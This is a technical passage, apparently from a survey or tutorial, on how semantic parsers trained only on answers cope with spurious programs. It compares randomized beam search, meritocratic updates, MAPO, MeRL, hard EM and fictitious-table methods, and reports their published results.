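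As a result, a Scene program that refers to position 2 rarely expresses what the worker wrote. The programming language that Guu and colleagues used still allows such references, and they make programs shorter. In Tangrams, by contrast, a program can describe a shape only by its place in the row or its part in an earlier action, so there are fewer ways to pick out the right shape for the wrong reason.

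SCONE records the state of the world after every instruction. For training, Guu and colleagues used these records to cut each five-instruction sequence into nine shorter examples, five with one instruction and four with two. In the main test, the parser had to carry out all five instructions and finish in the right state.

### Why short programs start ahead

The instruction about the man in the yellow hat, who moves to the left of the woman in blue, shows how a spurious program gets a head start. The parser writes a program one token at a time, with each function after its arguments:

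- The correct program is `yellow hasHat blue hasShirt leftOf move`, which has six tokens.
- The spurious program is `red hasShirt 1 move`, which has four.

Suppose an untrained parser chooses among ten equally likely tokens at every step. The spurious program then has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> and the correct one 10<sup>−6</sup>. The spurious program is a hundred times as likely only because it takes two fewer choices. Scene's language has more than ten tokens, so the gap would be wider if all of them were equally likely.

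A designer could avoid this by giving every program, rather than every token, the same starting probability. But that would require estimating how many programs can follow from each choice, which Guu and colleagues did not attempt.

The head start matters because both training methods use the parser's own probabilities to search for programs. If the parser gives the correct program a low probability, REINFORCE seldom samples it and beam search drops it. No update then raises its probability, and the next search misses it again. Each update also raises the probability of the spurious programs that the search found, which makes them easier to find next time.

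Wang, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing*, found the same drift with a weaker training signal. For most of their training questions they had neither programs nor answers, so they rewarded any program that ran and returned a non-empty result. Short programs were easier to find and more likely to run, so rewarding the programs already found made the parser prefer short ones even more. One of their remedies instead lowers the probability of the programs that failed and lets all others gain probability, including those the search has not yet found.

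### Adding chance to the beam

Guu and colleagues dealt with the exploration problem by making the search rely less on the parser. Their *randomized beam search* builds each new beam as follows:

1. List every one-token extension of the partial programs in the current beam, and sort the list by probability.
2. With probability ε, pick an extension at random. Otherwise, pick the most probable one.
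3. Remove the pick from the list, and repeat the second step until the beam is full.

With ε = 0.15 and a beam of 32, about five of the places at each step are filled at random. REINFORCE can also include random choices, but it draws its samples independently, so they often repeat. If a parser gives one program a probability of 0.887, about 28 of 32 samples will be that program. A beam holds that program only once and fills its other 31 places with different ones.

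The table gives the accuracy on sequences of five instructions, as the median of five training runs. All of these parsers used MML weights.

| Search | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam, 32 places | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary beam, 128 places | 46.4% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| Randomized, 32 places, ε = 0.05 | 45.5% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
| Randomized, 32 places, ε = 0.15 | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
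| Randomized, 32 places, ε = 0.25 | 48.6% | 27.3% | 35.7% |

On Tangrams, training failed completely with an ordinary beam, but adding even a little randomness to a beam of the same size got it started. A larger ordinary beam also helped on Alchemy and Tangrams but did worse on Scene. Perhaps it found more spurious programs there, although differences between runs could also explain the drop.

A random pick does not depend on the instruction, so it can lead the search to the correct program or just as easily to another spurious one.

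### Sharing the credit more evenly

Even a perfect search would not remove the spurious program's advantage. Suppose the parser finds both the spurious and the correct program for the man in the yellow hat. They earn the same reward, but MML weights them by their current probabilities, so the spurious program gets 99% of the credit and the correct one gets 1%.

To even this out, Guu and colleagues raise the MML weights to a power β and rescale them so that they again add up to 1:

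*q*<sub>β</sub>(*z*) = *q*<sub>MML</sub>(*z*)<sup>β</sup> / Σ<sub>*z′*</sub> *q*<sub>MML</sub>(*z′*)<sup>β</sup>

The sum covers the successful programs that the search found. They call this the *meritocratic* update rule, because at low values of β every program that earns the reward gets a similar push. For the two programs above, the shares are:

| β | Spurious program, probability 10<sup>−4</sup> | Correct program, probability 10<sup>−6</sup> |
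|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MML) | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Guu and colleagues warn that under ordinary MML the correct program may never catch up with spurious ones. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, proved this for the simple case of a single-layer classifier with one training example and several acceptable outputs. The classifier uses a *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If it learns by gradient descent on the MML objective, all the probability ends up on the acceptable output that started with the highest probability, unless several tied for highest.

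In such a classifier, the push on an output's score is its share of the credit minus its current probability. For the two programs above, MML's pushes start at about 0.99 for the spurious program and 0.01 for the correct one, so the gap between their scores keeps growing. With β = 0, both pushes start at about 0.5, so the spurious program stays roughly a hundred times as likely for a while. But its push shrinks as its probability approaches 0.5, while the correct program's push continues, and the two programs end up equally likely.

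Zombori and colleagues also tested whether a second example helps, which bears on the argument that the effects of spurious programs cancel out. They gave a network the same input twice, once with A and B as acceptable outputs and once with A and C, so only A satisfied both examples. They initialized the network to favor B and C over A. With three possible outputs, MML always found A. With ten outputs it missed A in 6 of 30 trials, and with a hundred it missed A in all ten trials. A loss function that gives all acceptable outputs the same push found A reliably.

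These outputs were labels with no parts in common, whereas programs share parts, so a parser can learn about a yellow hat from many of them. On the other hand, a parser has far more than a hundred possible outputs, and the advantage of short programs produces the kind of bad start that Zombori and colleagues had to set up by hand. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) attributes the effect to putting all the outputs through one softmax, and reports that computing the probabilities differently prevents it. Neural parsers usually apply a softmax to each token instead of to whole programs, so the theorem does not cover them exactly.

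### What RANDOMER gained

Guu and colleagues call the combination of randomized beam search and meritocratic updates RANDOMER. They compared it with REINFORCE, with MML using an ordinary beam of 128, and with the earlier system of Long and colleagues. These are the results for sequences of five instructions:

| Method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 52.3% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
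| REINFORCE | 44.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Beam-search MML | 47.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| RANDOMER | 52.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |

The last three rows show results from the settings and training run that did best on validation data. RANDOMER's advantage is clear only on Scene. On Tangrams it got about two fewer test sequences right than REINFORCE, and on Alchemy it barely beat the previous year's system.

In one training example from Scene, the MML parser gave a single spurious program a probability of 0.887. For the same instruction, RANDOMER's most probable program had a probability of 0.122, and three of its six most probable programs were correct. Yet the MML parser had a higher total probability of success, so it had learned this example better by the measure that both objectives use.

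The meritocratic rule deserves less of the credit than this example suggests. Guu and colleagues chose β separately for each world, and the best value was 0 only on Scene. On Alchemy and Tangrams it was 1, which is ordinary MML, so RANDOMER's gains over beam-search MML there came from the search. Varying β with the search held fixed at ε = 0.15 gave these medians:

| Gradient weights | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
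|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| β = 1 (MML) | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| β = 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Equal weights raised accuracy by about nine points on Scene but lowered it by about eleven on Tangrams. On Alchemy they made little difference to final accuracy, though the parser reached 60% on validation data in half the time. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β, while the parser's probabilities are still unreliable, and raising it towards 1 as they improve.

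The result on Scene may also be due to how RANDOMER's parser represented its unfinished program there. The two baselines took as input the last four tokens they had generated, whereas RANDOMER took the values those tokens had produced, such as the man a partial program had picked out. Its later choices therefore did not depend on whether the program had identified him by his hat or by his position. With this change and ordinary MML weights, the median on Scene was already 43.1%. Either change alone thus accounts for most of the improvement, so the 46.2% can't be attributed to meritocratic updates.

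The method in the policy-gradient row kept strictly to the policy-gradient weights and learned almost nothing, while REINFORCE scored respectably. The difference arises partly because REINFORCE made progress only when Guu and colleagues added random choices to its sampling. A rare program that turned up by chance then received full credit, despite its low probability under the parser. This made the weights more equal, much as a low β does. The main results therefore compare MML with a modified policy gradient.

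### When equal credit helps

Equal weights raise the probability of every spurious program in the set along with that of the correct one. Suppose a search finds 32 successful programs, only one of them correct, and the parser has learned from other questions to assign the correct program half of their total probability. MML gives that program 50% of the credit. With equal weights (β = 0), its share falls to about 3%, and the 31 spurious programs get the rest. Equal weights help when the parser's probabilities are misleading, but they discard what it has learned when those probabilities are good.

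The division of credit also depends on how many ways each program can be written. If a correct reading can take ten forms and a spurious one only two, weighting every form equally gives the correct reading five times as much credit, but in another question the numbers could be reversed.

Formal theorem proving shows how the division of credit matters when spurious solutions aren't a concern. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Training with GRPO mostly raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, and almost never that of the rarest valid ones. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given hundreds.

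He and colleagues then reduced the reward for valid proofs by up to a quarter, with larger reductions for proofs that were more likely relative to the model's other attempts. Over one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the model trained this way solved 8,023, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the model without further training. They also increased a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state, so the new reward may not explain the whole gain. Favouring rare successes could reinforce spurious programs in semantic parsing, whereas the proofs rewarded here are valid even when they are rare.

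### Giving one program all the credit

At the other extreme, a very large β gives all the credit to the most probable successful program. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue for this choice in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*. They point out that a model can do well under MML by assigning high probabilities to *any* subset of the successful solutions, although usually only one is right. MML also adds up the probabilities of solutions in training, whereas the finished system usually has to pick one.

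Their method first lists the possible solutions for each question. At each update, it picks the solution to which the model currently assigns the highest probability and trains on it as if an annotator had supplied it. One of their questions asks which player played guard for Toronto in 1996–97, and the answer is John Long. A spurious query that selects the first guard in alphabetical order also returns John Long. If the model assigns this query the highest probability, the method will reinforce only that query.

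Despite this risk, the method beat earlier training methods on six question-answering datasets by 2 to 10 points. The lists were mostly short, which probably helped. The median was five or fewer solutions per question on every dataset, whereas Guu and colleagues dealt with well over a thousand.

Dipendra Misra and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, compared both extremes on one task. They used SQA, a dataset of 6,066 short sequences of questions about tables, and wrote all the training methods as versions of one update:

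Δ = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *w*(*z*) [∇score(*z*) − Σ<sub>*z′*</sub> *c*(*z′*) ∇score(*z′*)]

The *intensity* *w*(*z*) determines how strongly the update raises the score of each program the search found. The *competing distribution* *c*(*z′*) determines which programs' scores it lowers. In MML, the intensity is the gradient weight defined above, and the competing distribution is the parser's probabilities.

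*Margin* methods raise the score of only the highest-scoring program that returns the labelled answer. They then identify *violators*, programs with worse answers that score above that program or too close to it. The standard version lowers the score of only the worst violator. Misra and colleagues introduced MAVER, which lowers all violators equally and made accuracy fluctuate less during training.

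### Steering the search with words

Misra and colleagues also wanted the search to find better programs in the first place. Random picks can rescue a correct program, but they don't favour it over a spurious one. Their *policy shaping* multiplies the search's preference for a program by e<sup>5*s*</sup>, where *s* measures how well the program fits the wording of the question. It is the sum of two parts:

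- the share of the program's column names and values that also appear in the question
- the number of matches from a list of 40 pairs, such as the word "most" with the operation `Max`

One of their examples is the question "what nation scored the most points", where the answer is England. The correct program selects the nation whose `Points` value is the maximum. `Nation` and `Points` both appear in the question and "most" matches `Max`, so *s* = 1 + 1 = 2. A spurious program selects the nation in the first row by taking the smallest `Index`. Only one of its two column names appears in the question and the program matches no pair, so *s* = 0.5. In the search, the difference of 1.5 favors the correct program over the spurious one by an additional factor of e<sup>7.5</sup>, or about 1,800.

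The word clues guide only the search during training, and the finished parser doesn't use them. When Misra and colleagues built them into the parser, accuracy on development questions fell from 44.1% to 37.1%, perhaps because the strong preference for matching words kept the parser from generalising.

The table gives the accuracy on SQA's test questions with and without policy shaping:

| Method | Successful programs it raises | Without shaping | With shaping |
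|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One sampled from the parser | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| MML | All, in proportion to probability | 31.0% | 32.3% |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.5 | All, more evenly | 31.7% | 32.0% |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | All, equally | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| Meritocratic, β = ∞ | The most probable | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Off-policy policy gradient | One sampled from the guided search | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Margin, worst violator | The highest-scoring | 43.2% | 46.9% |
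| MAVER | The highest-scoring | 43.7% | 49.7% |

On SQA, where the best earlier result was 44.7%, methods that credited a single program scored about ten points higher than those that spread the credit, except for REINFORCE, which hardly ever sampled a successful program. The opposite happened on Scene, where equal weights did best.

The result for policy gradient also reverses the order that Guu and colleagues found when they used policy gradient's exact weights. *Off-policy* policy gradient samples programs from a search guided by the labelled answer, then corrects for the difference between that search and the parser's own distribution. It has the same objective as REINFORCE but scored 40 points higher, and it beat MML by more than 11 points. Whether policy gradient or MML scores higher therefore seems to depend more on how each one finds programs than on whether its objective is a sum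 or a sum of logarithms.

Another experiment in the paper helps explain why the margin methods do well. Misra and colleagues combined the margin method's intensity with MML's competing distribution, which is equivalent to setting β = ∞. With shaping, this hybrid reached 41.9% on development questions, against 40.7% for the margin method and 32.5% for MML. Most of the gain over MML therefore came from choosing one program to raise. The choice of programs to lower mattered less, although MAVER's wider set of violators brought the figure to 44.1%.

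Shaping helped most where the update concentrated its credit. On the test questions, it added 6.0 points to MAVER and 1.3 to MML, but lowered the score by 1.2 at β = 0. Misra and colleagues examined the top program for each of 100 training questions after training with MAVER, and found that 53 were spurious without shaping and 23 with it. For a question about which teams had more than 21 losses, the parser trained without shaping looked for the number of losses in one particular row, while the one trained with shaping looked for numbers above 21. For the 23 questions whose top program was still spurious, MAVER gives that program all the credit.

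## Storing successful programs and learning which to prefer

A parser that searches from scratch at every training step can lose programs it has already found. If it samples a successful program with a probability of one in ten thousand under its current model, it learns from that program once and may not sample it again for thousands of steps. A *memory buffer* prevents this by storing the successful programs found so far for each question. But the buffer stores spurious programs along with correct ones, and both receive the same reward, so the learner still needs a way to choose which to favour.

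### Replaying the best program found so far

*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Chen Liang et al., 2016) paired a neural network that writes programs with an interpreter that runs them. To find the largest city in the US, a program would use one expression to collect the country's cities and a second to pick the one with the largest population. The interpreter runs each expression as soon as the network finishes writing it, and saves the result for later expressions to use.

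These saved results let the interpreter rule out useless next steps. When the network looks up a property of the United States, it can choose only among properties that Freebase records for that country. This reduced the average number of choices from about 23,000 to fewer than 100.

Training had two stages:

1. The parser runs a beam search with 100 places on every training question and stores the program with the highest reward so far, preferring the shortest if several tie. The network trains on the stored programs as if an annotator had written them, and then the search runs again.
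2. A new network, with random weights, trains with REINFORCE on the five most probable programs for each question. Their probabilities are scaled to add up to 0.9, and the stored program receives the remaining 0.1 on top of any share it already has.

The second stage therefore always learns something from the best program found, even if the new network assigns it a very low probability. On validation questions from WebQSP, the average F1 score was 60.1% with the first stage alone, 47.8% with REINFORCE alone and 67.2% with the combination. On the test questions, the system reached 69.0%, which closed nearly half of the gap between Yih and colleagues' results from training on answers (66.8%) and on programs (71.7%).

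The stored program can be spurious. If someone was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth will correctly answer a question about the place of death. Liang and colleagues give this as one reason not to stop after the first stage. Their other reason is that a network trained only on successful programs has trouble distinguishing related properties, such as parents and children. REINFORCE helps with this second problem because it lowers the probability of programs that score below the parser's average. It helps less with spurious programs, because once one with a perfect score is stored, a correct program can replace it only by being shorter. Until then, the spurious program keeps its extra 0.1.

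### Splitting the expected reward

Two years later, Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, replaced this fixed bonus with a method they call MAPO. It stores every successful program it finds and splits the expected reward for a question into two parts:

*G* = *p*(*B*) · E<sub>in</sub>[*R*(*z*)] + (1 − *p*(*B*)) · E<sub>out</sub>[*R*(*z*)]

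Here *p*(*B*) is the total probability that the parser gives to the programs in the buffer *B*. E<sub>in</sub> is the average reward when the parser chooses only among those programs, and E<sub>out</sub> is the average when it chooses among the others. The split leaves the objective unchanged and makes the gradient easier to estimate, because the learner can go through the buffer program by program and needs random samples only for programs outside it.

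Suppose the buffer holds two programs with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001. Ordinary REINFORCE with ten samples would miss both about 96% of the time and would then learn nothing from the question. MAPO includes both in every update, with a total weight of 0.004.

That weight is still too small for an untrained parser to start learning, so MAPO also uses *memory weight clipping*. If *p*(*B*) is below a threshold α, the update uses α instead. With α = 0.1, the two programs in the example would get weights of 0.075 and 0.025. Clipping distorts the gradient at first, but as the parser improves, *p*(*B*) rises above α for nearly all questions, and clipping no longer affects their updates.

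This puts MAPO between policy gradient and maximum marginal likelihood (MML). In MAPO, the total weight of a question's stored programs is at least α but less than 1. Policy gradient lets this total fall below α, and MML always sets it to 1. Within a question, each program's weight is still proportional to its current probability. Clipping therefore helps with questions that would otherwise be neglected, but it doesn't help a correct program when a spurious program for the same question has a hundred times its probability.

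MAPO's other addition is a search that never repeats a finished program. The search records every program it has tried, and once it has tried every continuation of a partial program, it marks that partial program as exhausted. The parser then samples only tokens that can still lead to an untried program. The search keeps its record in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can hold billions of these sequences in a few gigabytes of memory.

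For WikiTableQuestions, the search tried 50,000 random programs per question before training began. It also restricted programs using trigger words, much as Pasupat and Liang had done in 2015. A program could count rows only if the question contained "how", "many", "total" or "number", and could take an average only if it contained "average". These handwritten rules kept many spurious programs out of the initial buffer, so the statement by Liang and colleagues that MAPO needs no manual feature engineering is true only of the parser itself.

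### WikiSQL

MAPO's second test was WikiSQL, a dataset of 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) introduced it in *Seq2SQL*, with a SQL query for every question. They generated the queries at random, turned each into a stilted question with a template, and paid workers to rephrase it. Two other workers then checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

The queries are simple. Each selects one column, may apply an operation such as a count or a maximum, and filters the rows by a few conditions. Since the questions came from queries, every question has a program that expresses it, which many questions in WikiTableQuestions lack. Training a parser on answers doesn't use the queries, but researchers can use them afterwards to check the parser's programs.

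An ensemble of ten parsers trained with MAPO answered 46.3% of the test questions in WikiTableQuestions, the best result on that dataset in 2018, and 74.9% of those in WikiSQL. The WikiSQL result beat several parsers that had learned from the dataset's queries, although the best of those reached 78.5%. The best single MAPO parser got 43.8% on WikiTableQuestions, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' macro parser (43.7%), and 72.6% on WikiSQL.

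A comparison on development questions, with the same network throughout, is more informative about the training method:

| Training method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | under 10% | under 10% |
| Equal weight for all stored programs | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Only the most probable stored program | 39.3% | 70.2% |
| MML over stored programs | 39.7% | 70.7% |
| MAPO | 42.3% | 72.2% |
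| MAPO without clipping | under 10% | under 10% |
| MAPO without the non-repeating search | under 10% | under 10% |

Liang and colleagues take MAPO's lead over MML as evidence that expected reward is the better objective. Failed programs earn no reward and add nothing to MAPO's update, so the main difference from MML is that MAPO gives a question less weight when the parser assigns low probability to all its stored programs. This helps when a question's stored programs are all spurious, which may be true of many questions even on WikiSQL, because the initial search there tried only 1,000 programs per question and could easily have missed the correct one. But in the same table, a parser trained on expected reward with neither the search nor the clipping learned almost nothing, so the objective depends heavily on them.

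### Equal weights for searching, rewards for choosing

Liang and colleagues warn against giving all stored programs equal weight, because this teaches the parser spurious ones, such as a program that computes 2 + 2 for the question "what is two times two". But Guu and colleagues had found that equal weighting, which the meritocratic rule gives at β = 0, raised accuracy on Scene by about nine points.

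In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal and colleagues address a similar conflict between two other groups' results, and their answer applies here too. They argue that equal weights are good for *finding* varied programs and bad for *choosing* among them. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

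KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z*) log [*p*(*z*) / *q*(*z*)]

Swapping *p* and *q* changes the result. Suppose a question has two successful programs, A and B, and a failing one, C. The target distribution gives A and B equal shares of nearly all the probability. Here are two parsers and their divergences from the target in each direction:

| | A | B | C | KL(target ‖ parser) | KL(parser ‖ target) |
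|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Concentrated parser | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out parser | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The divergence in the first direction heavily penalises a parser for neglecting any successful program, so it is lower for the spread-out parser, even though that parser fails 30% of the time. The divergence in the second direction mainly penalises probability spent on failures, so it is lower for the concentrated parser, which gives B almost no probability. Training with equal weights reduces the first divergence, while maximising reward plus a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out reduces the second.

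If the aim is to fill a buffer, keeping B as a candidate does no harm until the parser has learned enough from other questions to judge it. Agarwal and colleagues counted the successful programs that each method found over a whole training run. The method with equal weights generally found many more than MAPO, especially on WikiSQL, and left a few per cent fewer questions without any.

They therefore ran equal-weight training first and gave the programs it found to MAPO, a combination they call MAPOX. Guu and colleagues similarly suggested starting with a low β and raising it later, but MAPOX keeps only the programs from the equal-weight stage and discards the parser that found them, along with any wrong meanings that parser had learned.

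On WikiSQL, MAPOX raised test accuracy from 72.4% to 74.2%. On WikiTableQuestions, the gain was only 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The explanation is therefore well supported where the initial search was small, but much less so where that search had already tried 50,000 programs per question.

### Learning a reward for better programs

MAPOX still gives every successful program a reward of 1. Agarwal and colleagues also wanted a reward that distinguishes between them, without anyone labelling programs as correct or spurious. Their *Meta Reward Learning* (MeRL) multiplies the usual reward by a score:

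*R*<sub>φ</sub>(*z*) = *R*(*z*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> φ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *z*)

A program that fails still scores zero. For a successful program, the score is the sum of eleven features *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, each multiplied by a weight φ<sub>*i*</sub>. The features include how many of the question's names, numbers and dates the program uses, how well its columns match the question's words, and how many expressions it has. For the question about silver medals, only the correct program uses a column that the question names, so a high weight on column matches would favour it over the programs that use gold medals or rank.

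The weights are hard to set by hand, so MeRL learns them together with the parser, using questions that it holds out from the parser's own training:

1. Take a batch of training questions and a batch of held-out questions. Let the parser write programs for both, and store the successful ones.
2. Update the parser on the training questions, using the current feature weights to score the stored programs.
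3. Measure how much probability the updated parser gives to the stored successful programs for the *held-out* questions.
4. Calculate how a small change in each feature weight would have changed that result by way of the parser's update, and adjust the weights in the direction that improves it.
5. Keep the new parser and the new weights, and repeat with another batch.

The weight on column matches rises if rewarding them on the training questions makes the parser better at the held-out questions. The final reward was higher for shorter programs and for programs that used more of the names and numbers in the question.

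Agarwal and colleagues also tried a slower method, Bayesian optimisation. It picks a set of feature weights, trains a parser with them, checks its accuracy on the held-out questions, and uses the results so far to pick the next set. This took several hundred trials on each dataset. The test accuracies below are averages over five runs:

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9% | 72.4% |
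| MAPOX | 43.3% | 74.2% |
| MAPOX with Bayesian optimisation | 43.8% | 74.2% |
| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1% | 74.8% |

MeRL scored 1.2 points higher than MAPO on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 points higher on WikiSQL, but these gains include the effect of the better search. The learned reward itself added 0.8 points on WikiTableQuestions and 0.6 on WikiSQL. Some of the gain on WikiTableQuestions may also come from extra training, since on that dataset the last three methods started from parsers already trained with MAPO.

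The same features were less useful after training. When Agarwal and colleagues used them to re-rank the programs of a finished MAPOX parser, accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell by 3.0 points. When the ranking also included the parser's own probability, accuracy was 0.2 points higher than without re-ranking. They point out that re-ranking is harder because it must also distinguish successful programs from failures, whereas the learned reward only chooses among programs already known to succeed.

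MAPO and MeRL could give the same answer using different programs. For a question about the densest tree in India, MAPO's spurious program found the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India. MeRL's program first selected the trees in India. MAPO's program was shorter, so here the preference for using names from the question outweighed the preference for short programs.

### Whether held-out answers are a sound guide

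The held-out questions are also labeled only with answers, so a program can match those by accident too. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their method is less vulnerable to this because it never uses the held-out successes to reward the parser directly. A preference gains weight only if learning it on some tables helps the parser on others. A preference for choosing the longest time instead of the last win will seldom help on other tables, because few of them have the same coincidence.

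The argument is weaker for coincidences that run through a whole dataset. If most medal tables rank nations by gold medals, a parser that confuses rank with gold medal count will do equally well on the held-out tables. MeRL could still discourage the confusion, since a program that uses `Rank` for a question about gold matches fewer of the question's words. But the held-out answers can't reveal the error, so that protection comes from the features the researchers chose.

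A simpler experiment shows how far the held-out signal goes when the search has already succeeded. A program has to guide an agent through a small maze it cannot see, following instructions such as "Left Up Right", which it must learn to carry out in reverse order. It earns a reward for reaching the goal by any route. Agarwal and colleagues put the correct route for each of 240 training mazes in the buffer, and in some runs added routes that reach the goal without following the instructions. All the agents learned to solve nearly every training maze, but they differed on new ones:

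| Training signal | Held-out mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and spurious routes | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| The same routes, with MeRL | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Correct routes only | 95.7% | 92.6% |

The spurious routes cost nearly 23 points on the test mazes, and MeRL recovered about a fifth of that. Its gain was twice as large on the held-out mazes, which suggests that the reward had partly adapted to those 60 mazes in particular. Held-out answers therefore gave useful guidance, but they were a poor substitute for knowing which routes were correct. (Agarwal and colleagues connect such accidental successes with reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.)

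### Training only on the likeliest program

MeRL learns a preference from outside the parser. *Hard EM*, the method by which Min and colleagues give all the credit to the likeliest successful program, relies on the parser's own preference. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden, here the program, and fitting the model to the estimate. In the notation used for MML, hard EM replaces the sum over successful programs with a maximum:

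*J*<sub>hard</sub> = Σ<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> log max<sub>*z* returns *y*</sub> *p*(*z* | *x*)

On WikiSQL, hard EM reached 83.9% on the test questions, against 70.5% for MML with the same network. The network used BERT, so the result isn't directly comparable with MAPO's. The same design had reached 86.2%, only about two points higher, when trained on the annotated queries instead of answers alone.

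The same idea had not helped in the MAPO experiments, where training on the most probable stored program did slightly worse than MML. One likely reason for the difference is the list of candidates that Min and colleagues built before training. It contained every query with up to three conditions that returned the labelled answer, with the values in the conditions taken from the question. Queries of this form covered 99% of the development questions, so the correct one was almost always available. MML gained nothing from the same list, so the benefit seems to have required both the complete list and training on only the most probable query.

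WikiSQL's annotated queries show that most of the parser's right answers came from correct programs. The parser answered 7,110 of 8,421 development questions correctly, and in 6,296 of those cases its query exactly matched the annotated one. Some of the other 814 queries were also correct, such as one that looked up Canberra in a second column of capital cities. Others were spurious. For example, when asked for the name of a battleship listed for a certain date, the parser produced a query that checked the date but not the type of ship.

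Hard EM can recover from a wrong first choice. One question in DROP, a dataset of questions that need arithmetic on a text, asks how many sports are in the Asian Games but not the Olympics. The correct calculation is 34 − 24 = 10, but the text also contains the numbers eight and two. After 1,000 training steps with hard EM, the model ranked "eight + two" first among the calculations that give 10. By 2,000 steps it ranked 34 − 24 first and kept it there, whereas with MML the spurious sum still ranked first after 8,000 steps. Hard EM can recover in this way if the model learns from other questions that such wording calls for subtraction. The correct calculation can then overtake the spurious one even while training on this question reinforces only the spurious one.

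Hard EM can reinforce an early mistake. Suppose a spurious program has a probability of 0.020 and the correct one 0.019. Hard EM trains only on the spurious program, which widens its lead and ensures that it is chosen again next time. The mistake persists unless training on the other questions counteracts it before the parser assigns the spurious program a high probability.

To reduce the risk of an early mistake, Min and colleagues mixed some MML updates into training. This raised the score on one reading task from 55.8 to 58.1 but made little difference on DROP, and they did not use it for WikiSQL.

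Longer lists of candidates make the first guess less reliable. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) compared hard EM with MML on two tasks in which the model had to find the right mention of an answer in a set of texts. Hard EM scored higher, 40.7% to 39.1%, when the median question had four possible mentions, but slightly lower, 18.0% to 18.4%, on questions from WebQuestions, where the median was 36.

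A more cautious version did better than both methods on both tasks, with 41.9% and 19.0%. It trains on a question only if the probability of the best candidate exceeds a threshold, which starts low enough to admit at least half of the questions and halves after each pass through the data. The model therefore learns first from questions where one candidate is clearly more probable than the others, and it can use what it learned from them when it later has to choose among 36 mentions that all looked alike at the start.

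## Testing programs on altered data

The training methods described so far choose among programs that return the right answer, without using any new data. If the last win in a table also has the longest time, a program that looks for the longest time returns the same answer as one that looks for the last win, so it keeps its full reward however the learner divides the credit. Altering the table can make the two programs return different answers, but the altered table has no labelled answer. How well such a test works depends largely on where the right answers for the altered data come from.

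### Fictitious tables

Pasupat and Liang call their altered tables *fictitious worlds*. They begin with every consistent program that dynamic programming on denotations can find for a question, and build each new table one column at a time:

1. Redraw the column's cells at random from its original contents. If the cells were all different, as the venues are in the athletics table, draw each at most once. Otherwise, allow repeats.
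2. Keep a sorted column sorted, so that the years still run from earliest to latest.
3. Make sure that anything the question names still appears. At least one position must be 1st, or a program that looks for first-place rows would find nothing.

Changing each column separately breaks the relationships between values in the same row. The altered athletics table has a 400m race that took 180.32 seconds, so a long time no longer implies a relay. It can also produce impossible rows, such as one for a person who dies before being born.

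Keeping sorted columns in order when their values are redrawn can leave a spurious program undetected. If a medal table lists nations from most gold medals to fewest, the ranks and the gold medal counts both stay in order, so the top-ranked nation still has the most gold medals. A program that uses one column in place of the other still gives the right answer unless nations tie for first.

Running the consistent programs on 30 such tables gives the groups described earlier, at most one of which is normally correct.

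### Choosing which tables to label

Answering each question for 30 extra tables would take far too much work, so Pasupat and Liang ask about only five. The most useful tables are the ones that split the groups into many small sets. Their paper illustrates this with three groups and two altered tables, here called A and B:

| Group | Original table | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last win | Thailand | China | Finland |
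| Win with the longest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
| Another spurious group | Thailand | China | China |

Suppose each group is equally likely to be correct. The uncertainty is then log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. If a worker answers "Germany" for table A, only one group remains. If the worker answers "China", two remain. The average uncertainty after the answer is:

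*H* = (1/|*Q*|) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> |*F*<sub>*t*</sub>| log<sub>2</sub> |*F*<sub>*t*</sub>|

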